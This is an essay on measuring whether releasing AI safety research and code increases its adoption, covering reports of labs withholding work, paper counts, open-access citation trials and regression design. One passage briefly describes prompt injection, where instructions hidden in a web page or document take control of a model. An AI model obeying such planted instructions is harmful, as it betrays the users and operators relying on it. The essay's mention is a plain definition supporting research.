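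Reports of specific rules rest on weaker evidence. The Financial Times published the account of DeepMind's embargo mentioned earlier in April 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that six months was the upper limit and that the company barred some papers altogether, including comparisons unfavorable to its Gemini models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also withheld work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All three outlets relayed the same Financial Times article, so they count as one piece of evidence. Carlini's post supports the general claim that approval got harder, but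 not the details. If the embargo works as described, it also gives researchers a rare chance to compare similar papers released at different times.

The reports from late 2025 and 2026 concern areas related to AI safety research. In December 2025, Gizmodo reported on a WIRED investigation that found OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. Because the investigation concerned economic research, it is only weak evidence of how OpenAI treats safety techniques.

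In autumn 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that Google no longer applies the restriction to new hires after they leave. An executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, but existing contracts have not changed. The clause covers criticism of Google and is not directly connected with the approval of papers, but it helps explain why so much of the evidence is anonymous. Named accounts come mostly from people who can risk giving them, and Carlini described being able to quit over such a disagreement as a privilege.

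### Reasons for withholding, and the bias each one causes

Delaney and Guest list several possible reasons why a company might not publish safety research, but they don't estimate how much work each one keeps private. The reasons matter for measurement because some lead companies to withhold their most useful work and others their least useful.

A method that makes a model safer can also make it a better product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, so a company may hold it back from competitors. But competitors may find the method themselves or hire someone who knows it, so a raw comparison of open and closed papers can understate the effect of release. If the release rates in the invented example were swapped, so that prominent authors opened 40 of their papers and the others opened 80, open papers would average 36.7 citations and closed ones 50. Openness would appear to cut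 citations by 27%, even though it still raises them by 10% for every paper.

Concern about public relations probably works in the same direction, at least for citations. A company that reports bad behaviour by its own model risks bad press, and the findings most likely to embarrass it are also the ones outsiders would most want to discuss. The use of techniques is harder to interpret. If a laboratory publishes a defence, later finds a way round it, and withholds the second result, other developers may go on using the defence for years. Its high adoption would then be due partly to the release of the first paper and partly to the withholding of the second.

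Dual-use risk is the danger that a publication will help attackers as well as defenders. Delaney and Guest consider it relatively safe to publish research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Some robustness research is safer unpublished because it could help attackers defeat a model's safeguards. They also mention national security, since foreign governments can read whatever competitors can. A paper's topic therefore affects its chance of release, and it also affects adoption. If companies need defences against attack more urgently than interpretability tools, a comparison that ignores topic will understate the effect of release.

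Researchers are more willing to spend weeks writing up a result if they expect others to want it. Released work will then be better than withheld work on average, so comparing the two will overstate the effect of release on adoption.

The effort of preparing work for publication may explain most of what stays private. A large company makes many small adjustments to its safety training, abandons experiments halfway and repeats tests on each new model, and much of this would interest nobody outside. If so, people who accuse companies of hoarding safety research are mistaking routine work for secrecy. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can check it without a public list of unpublished projects. Unpublished work on practical problems can also be important. A better defence against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control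 of a model, would be useful to almost any company that sells a model.

Even if the reply is right about most projects, a few exceptions could matter a great deal. Suppose a laboratory holds back ten pieces of safety work. Nine are adjustments that no outsider would use, but four other laboratories would adopt the tenth if it were published. Releasing all ten would lead to an average of only 0.4 adoptions per item. A legal duty to publish would make the laboratory write up all ten to get the benefit of one. A rule that could pick out the tenth would produce the same benefit with a tenth of the effort.

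These biases can occur at the same company in the same year, and their combined effect could be positive, negative or close to zero. A raw comparison of released and withheld safety techniques therefore can't be treated as an upper limit on the effect of release, although a similar comparison of journal articles often can.

### Counting what laboratories release

Researchers have tried several ways of counting the safety work that laboratories publish, and each count has gaps.

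For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, Delaney and Guest searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and searched arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. The first version left out some relevant papers because of an error in their code, which they corrected in September 2024. A reader who knew DeepMind's interpretability research reported that about half of it was missing from their data for the period. Most of the missing papers didn't have the search terms in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website. Delaney and Guest accepted this as a limitation but declined to add the papers, because adding them for only one company would have made the comparison uneven.

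Of the 80 papers on the corrected list, 31 were about better use of human feedback and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability. None were about ways to limit the harm from a model that its developer can't trust. The companies may have done no such research, they may have done some and kept it private, or the search may have missed it.

A broader count found many more papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025, and 795 from six American universities. They added Meta and Microsoft, covered a longer period, and included policy research and work on products already in use. Their main database had no Anthropic papers, so they collected those and OpenAI's from the companies' websites. They did not do the same for Meta, so they probably undercounted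 Meta's papers.

Strauss and colleagues also looked for papers on high-stakes problems with products in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial advice. These made up only 4% of the companies' papers. The researchers suspect that commercial incentives discourage companies from studying or publicising such problems. They may well be right, but the share at universities was only 6%, so the shortage alone is not good evidence that companies are withholding papers. University researchers lack the companies' data on how people use the products, which could explain the low share at universities.

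Blog posts are even harder to count. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and used a language model to classify each item as safety or not from its title. The safety share seemed to fall sharply at Anthropic and rise at OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's apparent fall may be because the count missed the separate alignment site mentioned earlier. OpenAI now has a separate alignment blog too, and DeepMind's safety researchers post much of their informal work on public forums. Counts that cover only a company's main research page will miss more safety work as this practice spreads.

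Another reader objected to using shares at all. Laboratories publish little of their work on making models more capable, and DeepMind publishes a good deal of ordinary science, which lowers its safety share. If a laboratory that publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others stopped publishing 60 of the others, its safety share would rise from 20% to 50% without any additional safety papers.

### The advantage of company money

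Papers from large companies also have an advantage in citations, whether or not their authors release code. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged about 78 citations and university papers about 22, after the researchers divided credit for joint papers among the institutions.

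Company funding shows a similar pattern. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. These medians are more reliable than the paper's headline claim that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% of those with other funding, because high impact meant at least 570 citations for the first group and at least 893 for the second.

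Funding type still predicts a single paper's citations poorly, because citation counts vary widely among papers with the same type of funding. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is about 1.8%.

Company-funded papers also cite one another about 2% more than the average across funding types would predict. This probably explains little of their advantage, because they made up only about a tenth of the sample and the tendency was even stronger among papers with other funding or none.

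Company funding is therefore a likely confounder, since the companies that pay for research also help decide what gets released. Comparing a company's released technique with a university's unreleased one will mix the effect of release with the effects of money, staff and reputation. But some of the companies' advantage may come from open release. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies earn many citations by supplying tools that other researchers build on, such as PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Meta created and gave away.

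## What happened when access to papers was randomised or mandated?

Researchers have studied free access in several settings where authors don't choose which articles become free. Some researchers picked journal articles at random to make free. Others studied articles that became free because of a university's mandate, a funder's rule or a licence between a publisher and a library. All of this work concerns paywalls on journal articles, which differ a good deal from secrecy about AI safety techniques, but it is still the best evidence on how much of a citation gap remains once selection is mostly removed.

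### What a lottery does to selection bias

Suppose the laboratory in the first invented example had chosen at random which of its six strong and four modest techniques to release, instead of releasing only the strong ones. On average, 60% of the techniques in each group would then be strong, and without release the techniques in either group would reach an average of (6 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 2.2 laboratories. Selection bias would therefore average zero, and the raw difference between the groups would average 1.6, the true effect over all ten techniques.

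A lottery also balances qualities that nobody recorded, such as how novel a technique is, which matching and regression can't promise to do.

A single random draw can still produce unbalanced groups. If the laboratory released five of the ten techniques at random, all five would be strong about once in 42 draws. Imbalances this large become rarer as the sample grows, and a confidence interval accounts for this chance variation by giving the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

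### Two trials with journal articles

Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008) ran a randomised trial with the American Physiological Society, reported in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*. Between January and April 2007, they picked 247 new articles at random from 11 of the society's journals and made them free immediately. Another 1,372 articles stayed behind the paywall for a year, the society's usual delay before making articles free. Editors took no part in the selection. The researchers told authors about the trial and let them opt out, which would have made the selection less random, but none did.

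Over the first six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads, 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more visitors, not counting known robots. They had 24% fewer abstract downloads, probably because people who could open the full article did so instead.

The free articles weren't cited more than the paywalled ones. Nine to twelve months after publication, 59% of the free articles had been cited at least once, compared with 63% of the paywalled ones. After adjusting for features such as length and article type, Davis and colleagues estimated that free articles had 0.95 times as many citations as paywalled ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.10.

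That interval is hard to reconcile with the gains of 200% to 700% that earlier studies had reported, but a gain of 8% falls well within it. Davis and colleagues had designed the trial to detect differences of about 20%, so it could well have missed a smaller one.

Nine to twelve months is also a short time for citations to appear. Davis (2011), in *Open access, readership, citations*, reported a larger trial that followed articles for three years. It covered 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities, with 712 free articles and 2,533 controls. The free articles again had more downloads, but they had no more citations than the controls and didn't get them any sooner.

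Davis's explanation is that most people who write papers work at research universities with good libraries, so they could read the paywalled articles anyway. The additional readers were mainly people who use research but rarely publish it. The 2008 paper adds that authors and readers share copies privately, and that researchers sometimes cite an article after reading only its abstract, or copy the reference from another paper.

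Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist and advocate of free access, replied on a mailing list the same day that Davis announced the second trial. Harnad (2011) objected that Davis had no comparison group of articles that authors had chosen to post themselves. If self-posted articles from the same journals had also shown no citation advantage, the trial would simply have failed to reproduce the usual finding, perhaps because of its sample size, fields or embargo. Davis's earlier remark that he saw the world as more complicated than "through the lens of advocacy" doesn't answer this objection to his method.

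Harnad was right that the lottery alone can't show that selection caused the gaps in other studies. Davis and colleagues seem to have seen the need for something similar, because in 2008 they said they were also following ten journals where authors could pay to make an article free. But the randomly chosen controls are enough to estimate how free access affects citations, even without Harnad's group.

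His point about the embargo is more damaging. Most of the control articles became free after a year, so the trials tested a head start of about twelve months. If free access raises citations by 20% while the other articles are closed, and an article gets a sixth of its three-year citations in its first year, the gap after three years would be only about 3%. That would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

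### A university mandate with incomplete compliance

Harnad also co-authored the best-known study on the other side, *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research* (Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues, 2010). It looked at four institutions that required researchers to post free copies of their articles: CERN, the University of Minho, Queensland University of Technology and Southampton's computer science school. If the citation gap exists because authors choose which articles to post, it should shrink when posting is required.

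The team compared 6,215 articles from these institutions with 20,982 articles from the same journals and years that had similar words in their titles. Researchers had posted about 60% of the articles covered by a mandate and about 15% of the others. The citation advantage of free articles was no smaller under the mandates. The team concluded that the advantage was "real, independent and causal".

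But 40% of the articles under a mandate were still not posted, and authors may have skipped the weaker ones. Gargouri and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it implausible, because a mandate that raised posting so much should at least have reduced the citation gap. However, the gap would not necessarily have shrunk. In a hypothetical institution, half the papers are strong and get 20 citations each, half are weak and get 10, and posting has no effect on citations.

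| | Strong papers posted | Weak papers posted | All papers posted | Citations per posted paper | Citations per unposted paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mandate | 20% | 10% | 15% | 16.7 | 14.7 | 13% |
| With a mandate | 70% | 50% | 60% | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15% |

The mandate quadruples posting and the gap grows slightly, even though posting has no effect. This only requires authors to be somewhat less diligent about posting their weaker papers.

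Timing may add to the problem. The articles came out between 2002 and 2006, but the researchers counted free copies posted as late as 2009 and took citation counts from November 2008. Some authors may therefore have posted articles that were already popular.

A mandate gives stronger evidence if the analyst compares all the articles under it, posted or not, with articles outside it, before and after it began. Authors then can't bias the result by choosing which papers to post. The effect will look smaller because the average includes articles that stayed closed, but the analyst can correct for that.

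Gargouri and colleagues also pointed out that part of any citation advantage is competitive and would vanish if every article were free. If two similar articles have 10 citations each, and making one free leads a single author to cite it instead of the other, the counts become 11 and 9. The free article appears to have a 22% advantage, although the total hasn't changed. Randomising which article becomes free wouldn't remove this spillover.

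### One library's licence and six answers

Ottaviani (2016), in *The Post-Embargo Open Access Citation Advantage*, studied articles that had been made open without their authors selecting them. From 2006 onwards, the University of Michigan's library put thousands of older articles by the university's researchers online for free under blanket licences with publishers. Ottaviani compared a sample of 3,850 of these articles with 89,895 articles from the same journal issues that had stayed closed.

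He worked out how many citations each opened article would have received if opening it had made no difference. Suppose an article had 20 citations before it was opened, while the other articles in its issue had 10 before that date and 15 after. The expected number after opening is 20 × 15/10 = 30. If the article got 25, it fell short by five. This is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one.

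The result depends heavily on which closed articles supply the expectation. Where the table gives a margin, it is for 99% confidence.

| Comparison | Change in citations after opening |
|---|---|
| Each article with the mean of its issue | −7.6% (± 6.8) |
| Each article with closed ones that had similar earlier citations | +3.6% (± 6.5) |
| The same, keeping only near-exact matches | +10.7% (± 6.4) |
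| Each article with the median of its issue | +18.5% (± 6.5) |
| All articles pooled, using means | +35.6% |
| All articles pooled, using medians | +94.4% |

Ottaviani gives a lower bound of about 20% for the advantage in his conclusion, but in his abstract he says it is as high as 19%. The abstract is closer to his article-by-article results. Three of the four are well below 20%, including one that is negative, so a lower bound of 20% isn't justified.

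The median comparison, which produced the 18.5%, tends to overstate the benefit of open access. Suppose an issue has three closed articles that each had 10 citations before the relevant date and then received 0, 2 and 10 more. The median of these later counts is 2, but the mean is 4. If an opened article is equally likely to follow any of these three paths, it will get 4 citations on average, twice what the median predicts, even if opening has no effect. Real citation counts are skewed in the same way because a few articles go on collecting citations for decades. Ottaviani preferred the median because it limits the influence of such outliers, but that is also why it sets expected citations too low. The matches on earlier citations are more convincing, and they suggest a gain between zero and about 17%.

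Michigan's articles may also have aged differently from the others in their issues. If well-known authors' work stays relevant for longer, it would have done better than expected even behind a paywall. Most of the articles were more than ten years old, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of free access when a paper is new.

### Journals that opened whole volumes

Journals sometimes make several years of back issues free at once, which gives analysts another comparison. McCabe and Snyder (2014), in *Identifying the Effect of Open Access on Citations*, collected every citation between 1996 and 2005 to articles published in 100 journals over the same years, mostly in ecology and botany. They also established when each volume, meaning a year of a journal, went online and when it became free. Their preferred model is:

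expected citations = exp(α + β + γ₁ × age + γ₂ × age² + δ × access)

α is a fixed effect for the volume, which controls for its lasting quality. β is a term for each pair of publication year and citing year, which controls for general growth in citations. The two γ terms allow citations to rise and fall differently for each journal as its articles age. Access records whether a volume was online and whether it was free, with a separate coefficient δ for each. For free access, exp(δ) − 1 is the proportional change in citations.

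McCabe and Snyder estimated the effect of free access by comparing volumes of the same journal that became free at different ages. *Plant Physiology*, for example, made its 1996 to 1999 volumes free in 2001, when the 1996 volume was five years old and the 1998 volume was three. The 1996 volume had been behind a paywall through its fourth year, so its citations gave a pattern for comparison. If citations to the 1998 volume rose above that pattern in 2001, after allowing for the general trend, they attributed the rise to free access.

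With no controls for quality, the estimated effect of free access was a 662% increase in citations. With volume fixed effects, the estimate fell to −8.7%, though with a wide margin of error. It was negative because citations peak about two years after publication and many volumes became free later than that, so their natural decline looked like an effect of free access. With age also controlled for, the estimate was an 8.1% increase, which was unlikely to be due to chance alone.

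The estimate could still be biased, because fixed effects remove stable differences between volumes but not changes that coincide with free access. If a publisher opened a volume early because its citations were growing unexpectedly fast, the estimate would wrongly include that growth in the effect of free access. McCabe and Snyder thought this unlikely, since journals seemed to open volumes in batches for technical convenience. They also had to assume that volumes of the same journal age in the same way. Only 6% of their observations were of fully free volumes, so the estimate depends on a small part of the data.

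An 8% gain is consistent with the first Davis trial, whose interval ran up to 10%. McCabe and Snyder also doubted that the trial could capture the whole benefit, because scattering a few free articles among paywalled ones isn't the same as opening an organised collection on a large platform. *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, their study of economics and business journals, gives this idea some support. They found no overall citation gain when articles went from print to online, but a gain of about 10% from JSTOR, a large digital library of journals. This is evidence about online access rather than free access, but it suggests that where people can find a paper matters.

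Although citations rose by 8% on average, they rose at the top-ranked journals and fell at the lowest-ranked ones, and the fall was statistically significant. McCabe and Snyder first suggested that a large free platform makes articles compete harder for attention. In their follow-up, *Cite Unseen*, they offered another explanation, which fitted data on more than 200,000 articles. Some people cite an article they know only superficially. If it becomes free, they read it, find that it doesn't fit their purpose, and leave it out. Citations lost this way don't represent lost adoption, because the people who dropped them were never going to use the work.

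### Inventors gained more than academics

Davis's explanation for his result implies that free access should matter more to people outside universities. Bryan and Ozcan tested this with patents in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (2021). In 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began requiring free online copies of the articles it had funded. The share of these articles that were free rose by 50 percentage points.

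Patents cite research both on the front page and in the body of the text. Bryan and Ozcan counted citations in the body, where inventors describe what they built on. Many front-page references are there for legal reasons. In *In-Text Patent Citations*, Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat found that only 24% of front-page references to academic articles also appear in the text of the same patent. An in-text citation doesn't prove that a company used a finding in a product, but it's closer to industrial use than an academic citation is.

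After the mandate, patents cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often. Patent citations didn't change for research without NIH funding or for funded research in journals that the mandate didn't affect, so a general rise in patenting is less likely to explain the increase. Academic citations to the funded research didn't change.

Because these figures average over all funded articles, the effect on the articles that the mandate actually opened should be larger. The usual correction divides by the change in access:

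effect on newly opened articles = effect of the mandate / change in the share that is free

That gives a range of roughly 24% (12% / 0.5) to 54% (27% / 0.5), provided the mandate affected patents only through access. If it also led authors to send their work to different journals, for example, part of the increase would have another cause. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles any such error, so 5% in the numerator becomes 10%.

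A US Department of Energy mandate produced much the same pattern. From 2014, the department required its 17 national laboratories to make their peer-reviewed articles free to read. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) used data on more than 300,000 publications and found that articles under the mandate were used 42% more in patents. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Clean energy why free access to scientific research is key*, that increase was in the body of patents, with no statistically significant rise on front pages, and academic citations didn't change.

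The evidence isn't entirely consistent. In a preliminary paper, *The Impacts of Open Access on Scientists, Inventors, and the Public*, Staudt (2020) followed about 2.8 million biomedical articles and recorded when each became free on PubMed Central, the NIH's online archive. With ordinary statistical controls, free access raised academic citations by at most about 7% and patent citations by at most 10%. Staudt then used the NIH mandate as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in access that should affect citations only through access. The estimates rose to as much as 50% for academic citations and 190% for patent citations.

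Staudt suggested that the articles opened only because of the mandate may have been especially valuable. This is possible, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the larger figures. They come from a division like the one above, which magnifies the effect of anything else that changed for NIH-funded work in 2008. Most of the academic increase also seems to come from researchers at universities in rich countries, who are the least likely to have lacked access. All of these studies find an effect on patents in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

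### What the reviews add

*Is the open access citation advantage real?* (Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman, 2021) reviewed 134 studies that compared citations to free and paywalled articles. Of these, 64 reported an advantage for free articles, 37 reported none, 32 found one only in some subsets, and one was inconclusive.

Counting studies in this way is unreliable because selection can bias them all in the same direction. This could happen if, for example, 60 studies all compared articles that authors chose to post with articles they didn't. Only two of the 134 studies were randomised. The reviewers rated three as having a low overall risk of bias. Of those, one found an advantage, one found none and one found an advantage only in subsets. The reviewers didn't average the results because the studies' methods and findings varied too much.

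Klebel, Traag and colleagues (2025) reviewed a wider range of evidence in *The academic impact of Open Science* and noticed that studies with more careful causal methods tend to report smaller effects. Their example is another study by Staudt, which found an advantage of 3%. Piwowar, Priem and colleagues (2018), in *The state of OA*, found that free articles had 18% more citations than the average article of the same age and discipline. Their study was large and careful, but it was descriptive and can't replace causal methods, because they didn't adjust for authors' choices.

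In their review, Klebel and colleagues found 485 studies on the academic effects of open science. Of these, 160 dealt with citations to free articles, and only nine dealt with open code, across all outcomes. This imbalance is the review's most useful finding for AI safety, because open code is the form of openness that matters most for reusing a technique.

### Most AI safety papers have no paywall to remove

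Most public AI safety work is already free to read, so the paywall studies apply directly only to the occasional safety paper behind a subscription. Those studies don't correspond to any of the releases in the table at the start, such as publishing a previously internal technique or adding code to a public paper.

A paywalled article is much easier to find and obtain than a secret one. Its title and abstract are public, thousands of people can read it through a library, and anyone else can ask the author for a copy, whereas an outsider may not even know that a withheld technique exists. Publishing a withheld technique would surely increase citations to the paper by more than the 8% that McCabe and Snyder found, but use of the technique may not increase by more than 8% if other laboratories were already close to the same idea. The paywall estimates are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum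 for the effect of publishing a withheld technique on its adoption.

Patent law offers a closer comparison. A 1999 American law made most US patents public two years earlier. *Patent Publication and Innovation*, by Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, compared the affected patents with their European "twins", which the law didn't cover. The US patents received more follow-on citations, and received them faster. Disclosing a patent earlier is similar to publishing a laboratory's method now instead of after an embargo. But a patent holder can still stop others from using the invention after disclosure, while a laboratory that publishes a safety technique usually wants others to use it and may have no legal power to stop them. The effect on use could therefore be larger for safety techniques.

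The comparison with code fails for a different reason. Klebel and colleagues observe that people can read and cite an article that isn't free, but nobody can reuse data that aren't available at all. Code lies in between, because a group without it can still rebuild the method from the paper, which might take an afternoon or several months. Inoculation prompting is mostly a change to the instructions a model sees in training, so a competent team could try it from a written description, and releasing the code might have almost no effect. A method that relies on custom training software would be much harder to copy, so releasing its code could have a very large effect. Neither effect can be predicted from a study of paywalls.

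The pattern across types of user may carry over to AI safety research better than the size of any effect. Davis found more readers but not more citations, and after the two American mandates, citations rose in patents but not in academic papers. AI safety could be similar if released code mainly helps engineers at companies that build products and rarely publish. An analyst who counted only academic citations would then conclude that the release had no effect. Searching the text of patents for a technique's name would find some of these users, but it would miss companies that use a safety method without patenting anything related to it.

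## How can openness be separated from the author and the topic?

At five leading AI conferences, papers with public code have on average more than twice as many citations as papers without it. *Position* (2026) reports this gap and encourages authors to share their code, but calls the link correlational. An analyst who can't randomly assign which papers release code has to control for each paper's authors, topic, quality and publication date to find out how much of the gap comes from the code.

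### A causal diagram for code release

A causal diagram draws arrows from causes to their effects. In a diagram for code release, prominence, topic and quality are confounders, with arrows to both release and citations. Timing is another confounder, because code-sharing habits change from year to year and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

Arrows also run from release to attention, such as press coverage and GitHub stars, and from attention to citations. The last arrow runs directly from release to citations, because some people run the code and then cite the paper.

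The analyst should control for the four variables with arrows to both release and citations, which means comparing papers that are equal on those variables. The analyst should not control for attention, because it is a mediator.

*Open Science in Astrophysics* (Joshi and Croft, 2026) shows how differences in papers' ages can distort a comparison of their citations. In its sample of 53,194 papers, the median paper with code on GitHub had 3 citations and the median paper without had 5. But the papers with code were newer, with an average age of 1.8 years compared with 2.4 for the others, and age was the strongest predictor of citations. After controlling for age, number of authors, length, grants and sub-field, Joshi and Croft found that papers with code had about 16% more citations.

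A collider, a variable that two others both affect, can bias an estimate only when the analyst controls for it. Klebel and Traag (2024), in *Might Open Data lower research reproducibility?*, describe a hypothetical model in which sharing data makes research more reproducible. In that model, an analyst who looks only at published studies finds the opposite, because publication is a collider.

Conference acceptance could have the same effect in a study of code. In a simple example, a conference accepts every strong paper but accepts weak papers only if they come with code. Half of all submissions are strong, and half of the strong papers and half of the weak ones have code. Strong papers get 30 citations and weak ones get 10, with or without code. The accepted papers without code are all strong, so they average 30 citations. The accepted papers with code are half strong and half weak, so they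 average 20. Among accepted papers, code seems to cut citations by a third, even though it has no effect.

### Why attention should stay out of the regression

Controlling for a mediator can hide much of an effect. Suppose releasing code raises a paper's chance of spreading widely on social media from 20% to 50%. Papers that spread get 40 citations without code and 42 with it, while papers that don't spread get 20 without code and 22 with it. Releasing code then raises average citations by 8, from 24 to 32, but controlling for spread shows a gain of only 2.

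- Without code, the average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 citations.
- With code, the average is 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 42 = 32 citations.

Releasing code therefore adds 8 citations. An analyst who compares only papers that spread equally widely will find an effect of 2, because that comparison leaves out the 6 citations that come from code helping papers spread.

Comparing papers that spread equally widely could even make releasing code look harmful to adoption. A paper that spreads widely without code probably has some other attraction, such as a startling result, so the comparison would be between ordinary papers with code and startling papers without it. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) discusses this as a form of collider bias, which can arise in addition to the loss of the mediated effect.

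Analysts often can't tell from the data alone whether a variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider, so they need other evidence about which variables affect which. *Causal inference*, an online chapter, reproduces an example by McGowan and colleagues in which several datasets all show an effect of 1 before any adjustment. Adjusting for the extra variable gives the correct effect, 0.50, in the dataset where it is a confounder. Where it is a collider, adjusting gives an incorrect effect of 0.55. Where it is a mediator, adjusting gives 0, although the total effect is 1.

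GitHub stars predict citations well, but that doesn't justify controlling for them. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found that stars correlate with citations for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and that the correlation typically grows as papers age. Alrashedy and Binjahlan found that the link between having a GitHub project and being well cited is especially strong for popular projects. We would expect both patterns if stars are a mediator between releasing code and being cited.

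*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, advises against controlling for anything determined after the treatment. *Regression and Causality* (2020) points out an exception. A wealthy laboratory might release its code and, months later, pay for a publicity campaign that it would have run anyway. Because the release didn't cause the campaign, controlling for the campaign removes some of the bias from the laboratory's wealth without removing any of the effect of releasing the code.

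A control can also depend on openness through how it is measured. Joshi and Croft controlled for paper length, but they could measure it only for papers that were free to read, so they entered zero for the rest. Their estimate that free access goes with 26% more citations therefore compares a paywalled paper with a free paper that has no text. For a free paper of median length, about 57,840 characters, the access and length terms add up to 0.231 + 0.068 × ln(57,841), or about 0.98, which multiplies one plus the number of citations by about 2.7. Joshi and Croft warn that the length term probably absorbs some of the advantage of free access. Neither the 26% estimate nor the 2.7-fold one isolates the effect of access.

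### A regression with author and topic effects

Citation counts can't be negative, and a few papers have far more citations than the rest. A count regression is designed for such data:

E[citations] = exp(author effect + topic-by-year effect + b × open)

The author effect is a separate number for each author, and the topic-by-year effect is a separate number for each topic in each year. "Open" is 1 if the authors released the code and 0 if they didn't. Because the terms are inside an exponential, their effects multiply. If b is 0.182, then exp(b), called the rate ratio, is 1.2, and release raises a paper's expected citations from 20 to 24, or from 100 to 120.

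Joshi and Croft instead predicted the logarithm of one plus the number of citations. On that scale, going from 0 citations to 1 counts as much as going from 9 to 19. A count regression is easier to interpret when many papers have few citations, as recent papers do.

Like McCabe and Snyder's volume effects, the author effect removes whatever stays the same, including qualities that no database records. This has a drawback, illustrated here by three invented authors who all write on the same topic in the same year.

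| Author | Average citations with code | Average citations without code |
|---|---|---|
| Always releases code | 60 | no such papers |
| Never releases code | no such papers | 20 |
| Sometimes releases code | 36 | 30 |

The author who always releases code might average 60 citations even without releasing it, or might average 50 without it and gain 20% from releasing it. Both explanations fit the data equally well because the author effect can take any value. The author who never releases code doesn't help either, so b can be estimated only from the author with both kinds of paper. The estimate is 36/30, or 1.2.

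A laboratory that released code with every safety paper would therefore contribute nothing to the estimate of b, however many papers it wrote. The estimate describes only authors who release code with some papers but not others, and they may not be typical.

Author effects also can't remove the bias that arises when an author releases code only for their better papers. The author in the last row may have prepared code only for the papers that seemed most promising. If those papers would have averaged 36 citations anyway, the true effect is zero and the regression still gives 1.2. This bias can be larger than in a comparison across authors. Some authors release code because their laboratory requires it, regardless of a paper's quality. Comparing papers by the same author removes the variation due to such rules, so the remaining differences in release are more likely to reflect the papers themselves.

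An author's prominence can also change. A student who released no code in 2021 may lead a well-known team that releases everything in 2025, and a fixed author effect would credit the code with adoption that came from the author's improved reputation. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) instead controlled for each author's h-index when the paper was written, which is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (2024) used similar author records for about 122,000 papers and found that posting a preprint was associated with about 20% more citations. These records reflect changes in prominence but miss qualities that don't affect citations, so an analyst can use them together with a fixed author effect.

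Most safety papers have several authors, so the analyst must choose whose effect to include. In machine learning, the last author often leads the group, and the first author usually does most of the work. A separate effect for the laboratory would account for its money and staff but not for differences between its researchers. If the estimate of b changes a lot depending on which effect is included, the authors' identity is probably still affecting it.

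### Why each topic needs its own trend

The topic-by-year effect matters a lot in AI safety because the field has grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) studied how safety research treats racial harm, using language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The number of safety papers at these conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

A safety paper from the end of 2020 could collect citations from 286 later safety papers at these conferences over the next three years. One from the end of 2022 could collect citations from 2,022 papers, about seven times as many. If the habit of releasing code also changed between those years, a regression that ignored dates would count the effect of the field's growth as an effect of releasing code. The average paper's citation count need not rise sevenfold, because new papers also compete for citations. The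 regression can estimate the actual change from papers of the same age and topic.

A single effect for each year, shared by all of AI, would mostly reflect growth in the larger field and leave much of the growth in safety research uncontrolled. The ten conferences together published about 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, while the number of safety papers multiplied by 38.

"Safety" may be too broad a topic. Silva counted 761 papers on interpretability but only 2 on control, the study of how to use a model safely when its developer can't trust it. Safety research also shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. Estimating a separate effect for each small topic would account for such shifts, but if a topic has only one paper in a given year, there is nothing to compare it with. An analyst would probably have to merge small topics into groups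 that contain papers both with and without code.

Errors in sorting the papers weaken the control further. When Silva had a second language model repeat part of the sorting, the two models agreed in 85% of cases on whether safety or ethics was a central concern of a paper, but chance would account for much of that agreement. Silva's definition of safety is also narrow and leaves out general work on robustness. A study of adoption that used a broader definition would find a different growth rate, so it would need to estimate its own trends.

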